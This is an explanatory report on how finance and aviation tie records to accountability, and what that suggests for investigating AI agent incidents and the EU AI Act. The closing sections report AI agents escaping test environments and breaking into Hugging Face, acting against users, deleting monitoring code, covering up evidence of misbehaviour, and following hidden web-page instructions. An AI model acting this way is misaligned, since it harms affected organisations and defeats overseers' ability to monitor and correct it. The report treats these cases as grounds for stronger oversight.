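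In April 2018, the British bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer platform, and many customers couldn't get to their money. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. The next year they fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 because he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB properly supervised the company that built and ran the platform. The regime had identified in advance who was responsible for that supplier, whereas Marta's airline and its developer could argue for months about who was responsible.

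### Knight Capital's 97 emails

All of these arrangements depend on someone acting on the record in time. Nobody did at Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares.

In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on its automatic order router, but a technician missed one of the router's eight servers. That server still held Power Peg, an old function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg broke a customer's order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop once the order was filled, but in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted the filled shares and never retested the rest of the function. The new code reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on.

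The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reports that from about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent emails that named the router and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". Ninety-seven of them reached a group of Knight's staff before the market opened at 9:30. Nobody acted on the emails, which Knight hadn't designed as alerts and staff generally didn't read.

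When the market opened, the eighth server began sending orders continuously. In about 45 minutes, Knight's router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades involving 397 million shares. Senior staff could see a huge position building in an account with a $2 million limit, but nothing connected the limit to the system that sent the orders. The monitoring screen didn't display limits or send alerts. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working properly, which made those servers run Power Peg as well. Knight lost more than $460 million.

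#### The market access rule and the penalty

Since 2011, the SEC's market access rule has required brokers with direct access to exchanges to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders above a preset financial limit. Brokers must also keep a written description of the controls, review them every year and have their chief executive certify that the controls comply with the rule.

The rule made Knight responsible for its controls, so the SEC didn't need to show that anyone intended harm. The SEC found that Knight had no adequate check comparing the orders leaving the router with those going in, and no written procedure requiring a second technician to review new code. Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk used test data in the real market. It had fixed that problem without checking whether its other systems could send bad orders.

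Knight's chief executive had signed a certificate in March 2012 stating only that the firm had "processes" for complying, not that its controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting mistake he hadn't noticed. It still charged the faulty certificate as another violation, but the certificate evidently hadn't led anyone to look closely at the router.

Knight settled in October 2013 without admitting or denying the findings. It paid the US Treasury $12 million, about 2.6% of what it had already lost. Knight's orders had moved the prices of 37 stocks by more than 10%, and some traders had got worse prices as a result, but the settlement did not compensate them.

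The more useful part of the settlement may have been the requirement that Knight hire and pay an outside consultant to review its software and controls. Knight couldn't dismiss the consultant without the SEC staff's written approval. The consultant had access to Knight's files and staff and had to send the report to Knight and the SEC at the same time. If Knight and the consultant disagreed about a recommendation and couldn't find an alternative, Knight had to accept the recommendation. The consultant couldn't take other work from Knight for two years afterwards.

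### Auditors and rating agencies that depended on their clients

Arthur Andersen was the outside auditor of Enron, a Texas energy company, for Enron's entire existence. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts and losses in separate companies. As investigators looked into Enron in 2001, Andersen's staff shredded documents about the company. Enron went bankrupt that December.

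Sarbanes-Oxley then banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. It also gave the choice of auditor to a committee of directors from outside the company's management, though the company still pays the auditor.

Andersen's fate shows that a consequence can be too large as well as too small. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002, and it stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then almost nothing was left of the firm. It had employed about 28,000 people in the United States, most of whom had never worked on Enron. Its collapse left four large audit firms, so a regulator would now have to think hard before destroying another. Regulators could face a similar difficulty with the handful of organisations that can evaluate advanced AI.

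Credit rating agencies had the same conflict of interest. They grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, and since the 1970s the borrower has usually paid for the grade. A bank selling mortgage securities could approach several agencies and hire the most generous. The official US inquiry into the financial crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

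Payment by issuers probably wasn't the only cause. The agencies' models also underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide. Corporate bonds, whose issuers also paid for ratings, did much better in the crisis. The agencies had decades of results on corporate bonds but very few results on the newer mortgage products.

Better evidence on how payment affects ratings comes from the 1970s, when Moody's had started charging bond issuers but Standard & Poor's still charged investors. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' grades for the same corporate bonds and found that Moody's grades were higher on average. After Standard & Poor's also began charging issuers in 1974, its grades rose and the difference disappeared.

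In 2010 the US Senate voted to create a board that would assign agencies to rate new structured products, much as Gujarat's reform assigned auditors to factories. The final law instead required a study of the idea, which the SEC published in 2012. Issuers still choose which agencies rate their products.

### Fines that cost a day's profit

Knight's penalty was very small compared with its trading loss. When a bank loses no money from its own misconduct, deterrence has to depend more on the fine.

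In December 2021, JPMorgan agreed to pay two US regulators $200 million because its employees had discussed business on WhatsApp and in other private messages that the bank didn't keep. Failing to keep the messages was itself a violation, so the regulators didn't have to prove that they concealed anything. This is a sensible rule for evidence that only one side could have preserved. But the fine equaled only about a day and a half of JPMorgan's profit, which was $48.3 billion that year.

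The SEC went on to penalise more than 100 firms for similar failures, which suggests that a well-known record-keeping rule had not been enough to change how people in the industry communicated. Even managers responsible for enforcing the rule had used private messages. The later penalties don't prove that the first fine was too small, because many of the messages were sent before it.

Under the deterrence condition, a fine of a day's profit can still work if it exceeds what the bank gains from the violation. Such a fine may be enough to make a bank keep staff off WhatsApp, which costs fairly little, but it is much less likely to be enough when a risky product brings in billions.

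### Regulators on AI agents

Financial regulators have mostly decided that their existing rules cover AI agents. In the United States, FINRA, the body that oversees brokers, says in *GenAI* (December 2025) that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. The risks it lists include agents that exceed their authority and reasoning that is hard to trace. It suggests that firms might store prompts and outputs and track which version of a model they used. Plyler (2025), in *FINRA highlights trends and risks in member firms use of GenAI*, adds that what a broker's chatbot tells a customer may count as official correspondence, which the broker has to review and keep.

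Jessica Rusu of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) said in December 2025 that the regulator would use the Senior Managers Regime to hold bosses responsible for wrongdoing involving AI agents, according to The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025). It is less clear what this would require of a manager. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the regime doesn't assign responsibility for AI to a particular senior manager, so each firm has to decide who holds it. Aveni's *AI agents and the SMCR* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee asked the FCA in January 2026 to explain by the end of the year how much assurance it expects from managers.

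*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), written for the FCA, took up the same question in July. It describes uses ranging from AI that a person uses as a tool to AI that acts continuously while a person watches the results. No firm that responded wanted to change the regime's model of accountability. Mills agrees that the model still applies, but warns that accountability gets harder to trace as systems become more autonomous and firms rely more on outside developers. According to Skadden's *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026), the review considers the regime effective where AI serves as a tool, works alongside a person or makes recommendations. That leaves out cases, such as Marta's cancellation, in which a person only approves the AI's actions or watches it act.

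In October the FCA published examples of good and poor practice, but the lawyer David Rundle argued that they did little to clarify what the regulator expects (Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026)). In November the FCA published a statement on agents. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that the FCA is mainly concerned with agents that move money, arrange loans or make investments, and that firms have to work out which of these activities need its authorisation. According to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026), the FCA reminded firms that their obligations stay with the business and its senior managers.

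So a bank can't blame its agent, and a named person may have to answer for what the agent does. But none of these statements creates an equivalent of backtesting for agents, in which a bank would have to restrict an agent once it made a fixed number of errors.

### Backtesting an airline's agent

The airline could borrow the Basel method with little change. It claims that its agent cancels the wrong ticket once in 50,000 cancellations, and the agent handles about 155,000 a month, so a correct claim implies 3.1 mistakes a month on average. If the airline's regulator used Basel's probability thresholds, the zones would look like this:

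| Wrong cancellations in a month | Zone | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if the true rate is three times higher | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | Green | 90.6% | 9.9% | None |
| 6 to 10 | Yellow | 9.4% | 57.1% | The airline must explain each mistake or add a human check |
| 11 or more | Red | 0.04% | 33.0% | The agent stops cancelling tickets until the airline fixes it |

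Everyone would know the consequences in advance, and the regulator wouldn't have to understand the model to apply them. The airline would also lose its reason to advertise an error rate it couldn't meet, since a lower advertised rate would bring stricter zones. The scheme assumes that mistakes are independent. If one faulty update cancelled 20 tickets at once, the agent would enter the red zone for a single fault, but stopping it would still be right.

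Counting the mistakes is harder. A bank knows by the next day how much money it made or lost, and it needs that figure to run its business. The airline may not learn of a wrong cancellation until a passenger arrives at the airport, and it has no comparable need to find out sooner. Because these mistakes are so rare, an outside auditor would have to contact a very large random sample of passengers. For an agent that writes reports or gives advice, people may not even agree on what counts as a mistake.

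The terms on which Knight hired its outside consultant would be easier to apply to AI. A developer could pay an evaluator whom it couldn't dismiss without a regulator's consent, and who reported to the developer and the regulator at the same time. METR has not had such secure terms in its work with OpenAI and Anthropic. But the SEC could insist on these terms because it had found violations and could take away Knight's right to trade, whereas AI developers generally don't need a licence to release a model.

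Finance also has an advantage that doesn't come from regulation, because firms can lose their own money when their systems fail. Knight bore most of the cost of its mistake, so other brokers had a strong reason to check their servers even if they thought the SEC's fine was trivial. The airline has less reason to prevent its agent from canceling Marta's ticket, because it can sell her seat again.

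Even within finance, the rules protect only people who deal with regulated firms. Mills reports that around 26% of UK adults trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice, and that few people realise the formal routes to redress won't apply if the advice is wrong.

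## How aviation connects records to accountability

The SEC investigated Knight Capital's trading failure and fined the firm for it. In aviation, separate agencies do these jobs. After a crash in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates the cause but can't fine an airline or ground an aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, can do both.

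International rules also separate accident investigation from blame. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets the standard for accident investigations in *Annex 13* (2024). Under that standard, an investigation's sole objective is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. Countries can still punish people, but ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015) requires any proceedings about blame to be separate from the investigation.

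Witnesses are more likely to talk to an investigator who can't punish them. The investigator may also have to criticise the regulator, which is hard to do from inside the same organisation. Congress made the NTSB fully independent in the 1970s. Before that, it was part of the Department of Transportation, as the FAA still is.

| Question after an accident | Who answers it in the US | What can follow |
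|---|---|---|
| Why did it happen? | NTSB | A public report with recommendations |
| Did anyone break a safety rule? | FAA | A fine, loss of a licence, grounding |
| Who owes the victims money? | Civil courts | Damages |
| Did anyone commit a crime? | Prosecutors and criminal courts | A fine or prison |

### From the flight recorder to a public reply

An airliner carries two recorders built to survive a crash and a fire. The flight data recorder keeps at least 25 hours of measurements such as altitude, airspeed and control positions. The FAA specifies 88 kinds of measurement for newer US airliners. The cockpit voice recorder captures conversation, radio calls and background noise. Investigators can work out engine speed from the sound alone, according to the FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026). Airlines must carry these recorders, whereas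 Marta's airline decides what its booking agent logs.

After a serious accident, the NTSB takes the recorders to its laboratory. If an aircraft crashes abroad, the country where it crashed normally leads the investigation, and the countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft can take part. Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13* adds that a country whose citizens were affected can send an expert, who may visit the site and is entitled to a copy of the final report. People affected by an AI company's incident have no comparable right.

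The NTSB relies on the companies involved for much of its expertise. It lets the manufacturer, the airline and the unions help gather facts, but it keeps out their lawyers and insurers and decides the cause itself. This is a compromise, since the engineers who know a part best may also work for the company that would have to pay if it failed.

The NTSB then publishes its findings and recommends changes. By law, the Secretary of Transportation has 90 days to answer each recommendation made to the department, including those for the FAA. The Secretary must state whether the department will adopt all, part or none of the recommendation, with a timetable for what it will adopt and reasons for what it refuses. Annex 13 also gives countries 90 days to answer recommendations from one another.

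The NTSB counts roughly four in five of the recommendations it has made over its history as adopted. That is impressive for a body that can't compel anyone, but the figure is somewhat flattering because the NTSB does the grading, counts a small change to a manual the same as an expensive new device, and gives credit for changes that took many years. The FAA faces no penalty for refusing a recommendation, but it must give its reasons in public, where Congress, journalists and victims' families can use them after the next accident.

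### Protected reporting

Crashes often follow near misses that nobody shared, so investigating crashes alone isn't enough. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 descended too early on its way into Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but no system carried the warning to TWA's.

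In 1975, the FAA set up a scheme for reporting safety problems. Pilots had reason not to report their own mistakes to the agency that could take their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over them, began collecting the reports instead through its Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes names and other identifying details before adding reports to a public database. The system has received more than two million reports, and NASA says it has never revealed a reporter's identity.

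A pilot who reports a mistake also gets some protection from punishment. The FAA can still find that she broke a rule, but it waives the fine or suspension if:

- she broke the rule by accident;
- the event involved no crime or accident and didn't show that she was unfit to fly;
- the FAA had not found her in violation in the previous five years;
- she sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of learning about it.

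When someone files a safety report with NASA, the FAA can't use the report itself against them unless it concerns an accident or a crime. NASA passes on reports of accidents and crimes with the names still attached.

Many airlines have their own schemes. In one kind, employees report mistakes to a committee from the airline, the union and the FAA. It doesn't protect crime, falsification, drug or alcohol use, or deliberate disregard for safety. In another kind, the airline downloads data from ordinary flights and looks for problems such as overly fast landing approaches. The FAA can't use data from an approved scheme to punish the airline or its crews, except for criminal or deliberate acts. Often only a union representative can find out who was flying.

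People in aviation call this approach "just culture". EU law defines it as a culture in which people aren't punished for decisions in keeping with their experience and training, but gross negligence and wilful violations aren't tolerated.

#### Whether protection increases reporting

Some of the best evidence comes from Denmark, which passed a law in 2001 protecting air traffic controllers and pilots who reported mistakes. Danish controllers filed 15 reports in the year before the law and 980 in the first year of the new system. Most of the increase must have come from incidents they would previously have kept quiet about, since it is very unlikely that they suddenly made 65 times as many mistakes.

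The law also made reporting compulsory and penalized failure to report, so the result can't be credited to the protection alone. Still, that duty would have been hard to enforce if controllers had expected to be punished for complying.

Michal Tamuz, who studies organisations, found that pilots' reports to NASA rose in the United States in the 1980s after the FAA installed software that automatically detected aircraft flying too close together. Pilots had more reason to want the waiver once the FAA was more likely to catch them. The waiver is valuable only because pilots would otherwise face a penalty, so penalties can increase reporting when a prompt report lets people avoid them.

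NASA's scheme is a good answer to the objection that punishment makes people hide mistakes, at least for honest mistakes by individuals. It is a weaker answer for companies because it mainly helps pilots and other workers, who have little to gain from an unsafe flight, while an airline or AI developer may have saved money by neglecting a safety problem.

More reports also don't guarantee that anyone will act. On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. In records from October 2021 to December 2024, the NTSB found 15,214 occasions when helicopters and airliners there came within about a mile of each other and less than 400 feet apart vertically. In 85 cases, they were within 1,500 feet of each other and less than 200 feet apart vertically. The FAA had the data but hadn't moved the helicopter route. In July 2026, the NTSB's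 chair was still urging Congress to end a months-long standoff over competing aviation safety bills (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation*).

### The penalties that remain

Pilots can still lose their licences. In 2009, two Northwest Airlines pilots flew more than 100 miles past Minneapolis while using their laptops, and the FAA revoked their licences within a week. Pilots can appeal a revocation to the NTSB, so the two agencies' roles aren't completely separate.

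The FAA had to make its case without the cockpit recording, because its rules forbid it to use these recordings for fines or action against a licence. But once the FAA returns a recorder to the airline, it has no control over what the airline does with the contents. When the FAA proposed longer recordings, 37 commenters raised privacy concerns. Some feared that employers would misinterpret conversations and that crews would censor themselves, which could cause accidents.

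The FAA can also ground every aircraft of one type or suspend an airline's right to operate. Grounding stops the danger while investigators are still working.

Victims have to go elsewhere for compensation. On international flights, the Montreal Convention requires an airline to pay proven damages for a passenger's death or injury, up to about $200,000, even if the airline did nothing wrong. Above that, the airline must pay unless it proves that it wasn't negligent or that someone else was solely to blame. Families can also sue the manufacturer.

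US law bars families from using the NTSB's report as evidence in these lawsuits. If courts could use the report to decide who pays, every company helping with an investigation would have a reason to withhold facts and argue over each sentence. The restriction also means that a jury may never see the best available account of what went wrong. It covers the NTSB's conclusions but not the underlying facts, so families can use the investigators' factual reports and hire their own experts to interpret them. A similar rule for AI would let Marta use the airline's log in court, but not an investigator's opinion about why the agent chose her booking.

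### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. In both cases, a false reading from a single sensor had triggered MCAS, software that repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down.

The FAA certified the 737 MAX, but Boeing did much of the certification work. The FAA lets manufacturers' employees check on its behalf that a design meets the rules. By November 2016, it had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. Some delegation is hard to avoid, because the FAA can't employ a specialist in every part of an airliner. But the people doing the checks worked for Boeing, which had a strong interest in getting the aircraft approved quickly.

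During development, Boeing made MCAS much more powerful. The FAA staff who decided what pilots needed to learn didn't know this, and MCAS didn't appear in the pilots' manual. Boeing later admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the change.

Divers recovered the flight recorder within days of the Lion Air crash, and by the end of November Indonesian investigators had published its data, including the repeated nose-down commands. The FAA had already ordered airlines to warn their pilots. In December, an internal FAA analysis estimated that, without a fix, the flaw could cause about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA nevertheless let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

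The crash count alone would not have justified grounding the aircraft in December. By March 2019, the 737 MAX had made roughly half a million flights. If it had been as safe as a typical modern airliner, with about one fatal accident in 5 million flights, the expected number of crashes would have been 0.1. The chance of at least one would then have been

1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 10%

and the chance of two or more about 0.5%. One crash could plausibly have been bad luck. The investigators, though, had evidence of a cause that was present in every 737 MAX, which is much more informative than a single crash in a statistical record.

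After the second crash, China grounded the aircraft within a day. The FAA waited another two days, until satellite tracking data and wreckage suggested that the two flights had behaved alike. The U.S. grounding lasted 20 months.

In 2021, Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge. Only about $244 million was a criminal penalty. Most of the rest was compensation for airlines, and $500 million went to the victims' families. Prosecutors charged one individual, a Boeing technical pilot, who was found not guilty. Congress also tightened the FAA's control over delegation, in part by requiring the FAA to approve the Boeing employees who act for it.

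The investigators therefore found the problem in time, but the regulator didn't use its power to act on it. Separating the two bodies protects the investigation from the regulator but can't make the regulator act.

### The missing bolts and the overwritten recording

On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 a few minutes after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, fills a space where some airlines have an emergency exit. All 177 people on board survived.

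The NTSB found that four bolts meant to hold the plug in place were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug in September 2023 so that others could repair some rivets. Boeing's procedures called for a record of the removal, which would have prompted an inspection, but nobody made one. Boeing couldn't tell the NTSB who had done the work, and the factory's security system had recorded over the video. Investigators learned from a photo that Boeing employees had shared in a text message that the plug had been put back without some of its bolts.

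The cockpit recording was also lost, because the recorder kept only the last two hours and nobody switched it off in time after the landing. This mattered less for finding the cause, which lay in the factory, but it deprived the NTSB of evidence about how the crew handled the emergency.

The NTSB had warned for years that cockpit voice recorders could overwrite evidence before investigators retrieved it. In July 2017, an Air Canada jet lined up to land on a San Francisco taxiway where other aircraft were waiting. It descended to 100 feet and flew over two of them before climbing away. The recorder overwrote the crew's conversation before Air Canada officials understood how serious the incident was. In October 2018, the NTSB recommended that new aircraft carry recorders that hold 25 hours of audio, and it listed 14 events in which investigators had lost recordings. By January 2024, it had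 counted at least 14 more.

European regulators required 25-hour cockpit voice recorders on large new aircraft from 2021. The FAA proposed a similar rule in December 2023, a month before the door plug accident, but it would not have required airlines to replace recorders on existing aircraft. Congress added that requirement for airliners in May 2024. The FAA's final rule, issued in February 2026, covers new airliners built since 16 May 2025, with later dates for smaller aircraft. Airlines must also refit their existing airliners by 16 May 2030, according to the FAA's *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)*.

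The fleet will therefore be refitted almost 12 years after the recommendation. For a new aircraft, the longer recorder costs at most about $5,200 more than the old kind. Refitting costs roughly $25,000 per recorder, or about $580 million for the more than 23,000 aircraft the FAA counted. The NTSB told the FAA that this count was too high. Even at the FAA's figure, the delay seems hard to justify for new aircraft.

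The penalties came much faster. The FAA grounded 171 aircraft the day after the accident, and most were flying again within a few weeks. It also capped 737 MAX production at 38 a month until October 2025. Boeing paid Alaska Airlines about $160 million in initial compensation. In September 2025, the FAA proposed a $3.1 million fine for safety violations, including those involving the door plug. The fine was small compared with what the production cap cost Boeing.

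In June 2025, the NTSB blamed the accident on Boeing's failure to give factory workers adequate training, guidance and supervision, and it also criticised the FAA's oversight. A prosecutor might have looked for whoever forgot the bolts, but the NTSB was trying to prevent another accident, so it had more reason to ask why a missing record could go unnoticed until the panel blew out.

### Proposals for investigating AI incidents

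OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 after a series of near misses. OpenAI had failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). As with TWA 514, the warnings didn't reach anyone who acted on them.

On 28 July, METR published a proposal for independent investigations. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from several companies deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

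Investigators would first establish which models were involved, what safeguards were active, whether the agents deceived anyone and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause in the models' training and assess whether the developer's planned fix would remove it. They would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. Ideally, they could also retrain a model without part of that data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

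The cause matters because it determines the fix. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* gives the example of a model that deletes the code monitoring it. If the model was confused and trying to speed things up, a simple filter that holds destructive commands for human approval may be enough. If it was trying to escape oversight, it will probably find a way around the filter.

METR's plan would still depend on companies' cooperation. In the Guardian article *OpenAI models went rogue. We urgently need a better 'hugging face' investigation*, Arnold and Llerena call for a federal investigator modelled on the NTSB. According to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, they want it to be able to compel documents and testimony and to work with outside experts such as METR. To protect developers, it would open investigations only on clear triggers and confine them to the incident, and the law would protect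 some confidential information.

Members of Congress have proposed parts of this. A House bill from July would make companies report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and preserve evidence, including the model itself. It would also let regulators slow, restrict, suspend or shut down a system, depending on the threat (Office of Rep. Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*). Another bipartisan bill, from November, would create a review board for cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*).

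The US government set up a similar review board in 2022, the Cyber Safety Review Board, modeled on the NTSB. It published a highly critical report on a breach at Microsoft, but it couldn't compel evidence. The Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025, while they were investigating attacks on telephone companies. A new board would need the power to compel evidence and members whom the government couldn't dismiss so easily.

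Aviation also pairs its investigator with a regulator. The NTSB's recommendations are influential partly because the FAA has to answer them and can order changes. No US agency certifies AI models as the FAA certifies aircraft, so an investigator of AI incidents might make recommendations that nobody has to answer. The House bill's power to suspend systems would fill part of this gap. *Beyond Training* (2026) warns that if the same body plays several of these roles, companies may suppress reports or regulators may politicise them, so a new law should keep the power to investigate separate from the power to order changes.

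#### Reporting near misses in AI

AI has no equivalent of NASA's reporting system. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found no widely adopted way to collect reports of near misses. It also cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Better monitoring software is therefore unlikely to make human reports unnecessary.

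One proposal, SAFE, would have companies notify an affected organisation immediately, file a confidential report within four business days and publish preliminary findings within 30 days. In *Flight recorders without immunity*, TinyFish, a company that builds web agents, points out that SAFE has neither an independent body to receive the reports nor any waiver of penalties. The records a company preserves may therefore be used as evidence against it in a lawsuit.

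That does deter voluntary reporting, but full immunity for companies would be a mistake because it would stop Hugging Face from recovering its losses from OpenAI. Protecting engineers and reducing fines for companies that report promptly would still allow such claims. Most near misses have no victims, so companies would lose little by reporting them.

### How AI systems differ from aircraft

Aircraft of one type share a design and do much the same job, whereas one AI model may run in thousands of unrelated businesses, each with its own instructions and tools. If an airline's agent cancels strangers' tickets, the fault may lie in the model or in the airline's surname search. Withdrawing the model from service would also stop a hospital's scheduling agent that uses it, perhaps for no reason. There is also no agreed way to count such failures. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether one fault that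 recurs across many deployments is one incident or many.

AI investigators also have an advantage because models can be copied. Crash investigators cannot test what a dead pilot would have done with a different warning light, but researchers can rerun a model from the same moment hundreds of times, as Anthropic did after its own models' break-ins. This requires access to the model. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model involved, and METR's investigators could not query it. Restricting access to a dangerous model is sensible, but investigators should still be able to test it under secure conditions.

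Frequent model updates put investigators under time pressure. The NTSB took almost 18 months to finish its door plug report, and the 737 MAX was still in production at the end. An AI developer might have replaced its model several times by then. The NTSB usually publishes preliminary facts within about a month, and METR similarly suggests that investigators could publish a narrower first investigation before the full one. The final report would still be useful if the cause lay in a training method the developer was using for newer models.

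AI also has no standard recorder. A regulator chooses the measurements that an airliner's recorder captures, while two companies' agents may keep quite different logs. A similar list of measurements for agents wouldn't be enough. The recorder would also have to keep a copy of what the agent read, because outside material can affect its behaviour. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) gives the example of an agent that follows malicious instructions hidden on a web page, which may have changed or disappeared before investigators see it.

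Unlike an aircraft, an agent may also interfere with its own record. In October, METR argued that companies should protect their observability tools the way they protect critical security systems, because AI systems have started to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. An agent's recorder should therefore be somewhere the agent can't reach, such as a separate server.

Calculating aviation's accident rates also requires a count of flights, such as the half million in the 737 MAX calculation, and AI has no equivalent record. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) improves on general AI incident databases by requiring details of how an agent failed, but it relies on public sources, which rarely include a count of agents' tasks. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* notes that public reports also tend to leave out the agent's written reasoning and browser history. A registry could ask each developer for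 monthly task counts, though an agent's tasks are harder to define than a robotaxi company's mileage. Investigators can look for the cause of a single serious incident without this count, which is a good reason to start with investigations.

A more serious obstacle is that the company under investigation usually holds the evidence, as Tesla did after the Key Largo crash. After a plane crash, by contrast, the authorities can guard the wreckage, and US law requires the airline to preserve its records for the NTSB. Most of the proposals for AI would take time to set up, since a new agency has to hire people who understand these systems. A duty to preserve evidence could begin much sooner. After any serious incident, a developer would have to keep the exact model, its instructions and complete logs, and deposit a cryptographic hash of the files with a regulator.

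Few incidents would justify this much effort. The NTSB doesn't investigate lost luggage, and a federal investigator shouldn't examine each of the 37 tickets that Marta's airline wrongly cancels in a year. The airline can investigate most of them and report the totals. An outside investigator should step in if the agent cancels thousands of tickets at once, or if several airlines using the same model report the same mistake. Someone will notice that shared mistake only if the airlines send their reports to the same place.

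## What AI law requires beyond record-keeping

Several AI laws require companies to keep records and send incident reports to one place, as aviation does. Few require independent measurement, and even fewer give someone like Marta a way to get compensation.

The European Union's AI Act is the most detailed of these laws, but most of it wouldn't apply to the airline's booking agent. The Act's main duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess people's credit or act as a safety component in a medical device. An agent that cancels tickets isn't high-risk under the Act. The airline does have to tell Daniel that he is dealing with an AI system, but that doesn't help Marta, who never used the chat. Her best claim probably comes from the EU's air passenger rules, which entitle people to compensation when an airline refuses to carry them despite a valid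 booking. Those rules apply whether software or a clerk made the mistake.

The Act does cover hiring. Suppose Marta applies for a job at the airline, and a screening tool the airline bought from a software company gives her application a low score.

### Logs and incident reports under the EU AI Act

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can trace how they worked. It lists specific fields to record only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. The developer of a hiring tool largely decides what to record, so the log might hold an applicant's score without the reason for it.

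Article 19 requires the developer to keep the logs it controls for at least six months (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). Article 26 puts the same duty on the airline. Six months may be too short, since a rejected applicant could take longer to suspect a pattern.

Article 72 is the closest the Act comes to requiring a track record. The developer must collect and analyse data on the tool's performance for as long as the tool is in use, following a written plan. But the developer writes the plan, chooses the measures and evaluates the results, which it doesn't have to publish. The original law would also have required these plans to follow a common template. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced that requirement with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. This gives developers more freedom to fit the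 plan to the product, but it will make hiring tools harder to compare.

Article 73 covers serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Marta's low score would count only if it broke such a law, for example because the tool marked down women. The developer must report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, or within 10 days if someone has died and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The regulator must then take appropriate measures within seven days, according to the European Commission's *Article 73*.

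Those measures can include a recall, as Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* points out. The developer must also investigate the incident and tell the authorities before changing the system in ways that might affect later analysis. The notice requirement helps protect evidence, but the developer is still investigating itself, whereas outside investigators examine airline crashes.

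A weakness of the deadlines is that they start only when the developer becomes aware of an incident. Anthropic held the transcripts of its models' break-ins for months before anyone read them, and such a deadline would not have started until someone did. A tool that scores women lower is even harder to notice, because no single applicant can see the pattern and the log records each rejection as a completed task.

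### Who checks a high-risk system

Before selling a high-risk system, the developer needs a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For a hiring tool, the developer does this check itself. Among the uses the Act lists as high-risk, only biometric systems can currently need an outside assessor. Where AI is part of a product such as a medical device, the safety rules for that product determine whether an outsider must assess it. The developer normally chooses and pays the outside assessor, called a notified body and usually a private company, as Gujarat's factories did before the reform.

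The Digital Omnibus improves on this for some systems. It puts the EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, in charge of most systems whose developer also built the underlying model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. If one of these needs an outside assessment, the Commission assigns the notified body, although the developer still pays.

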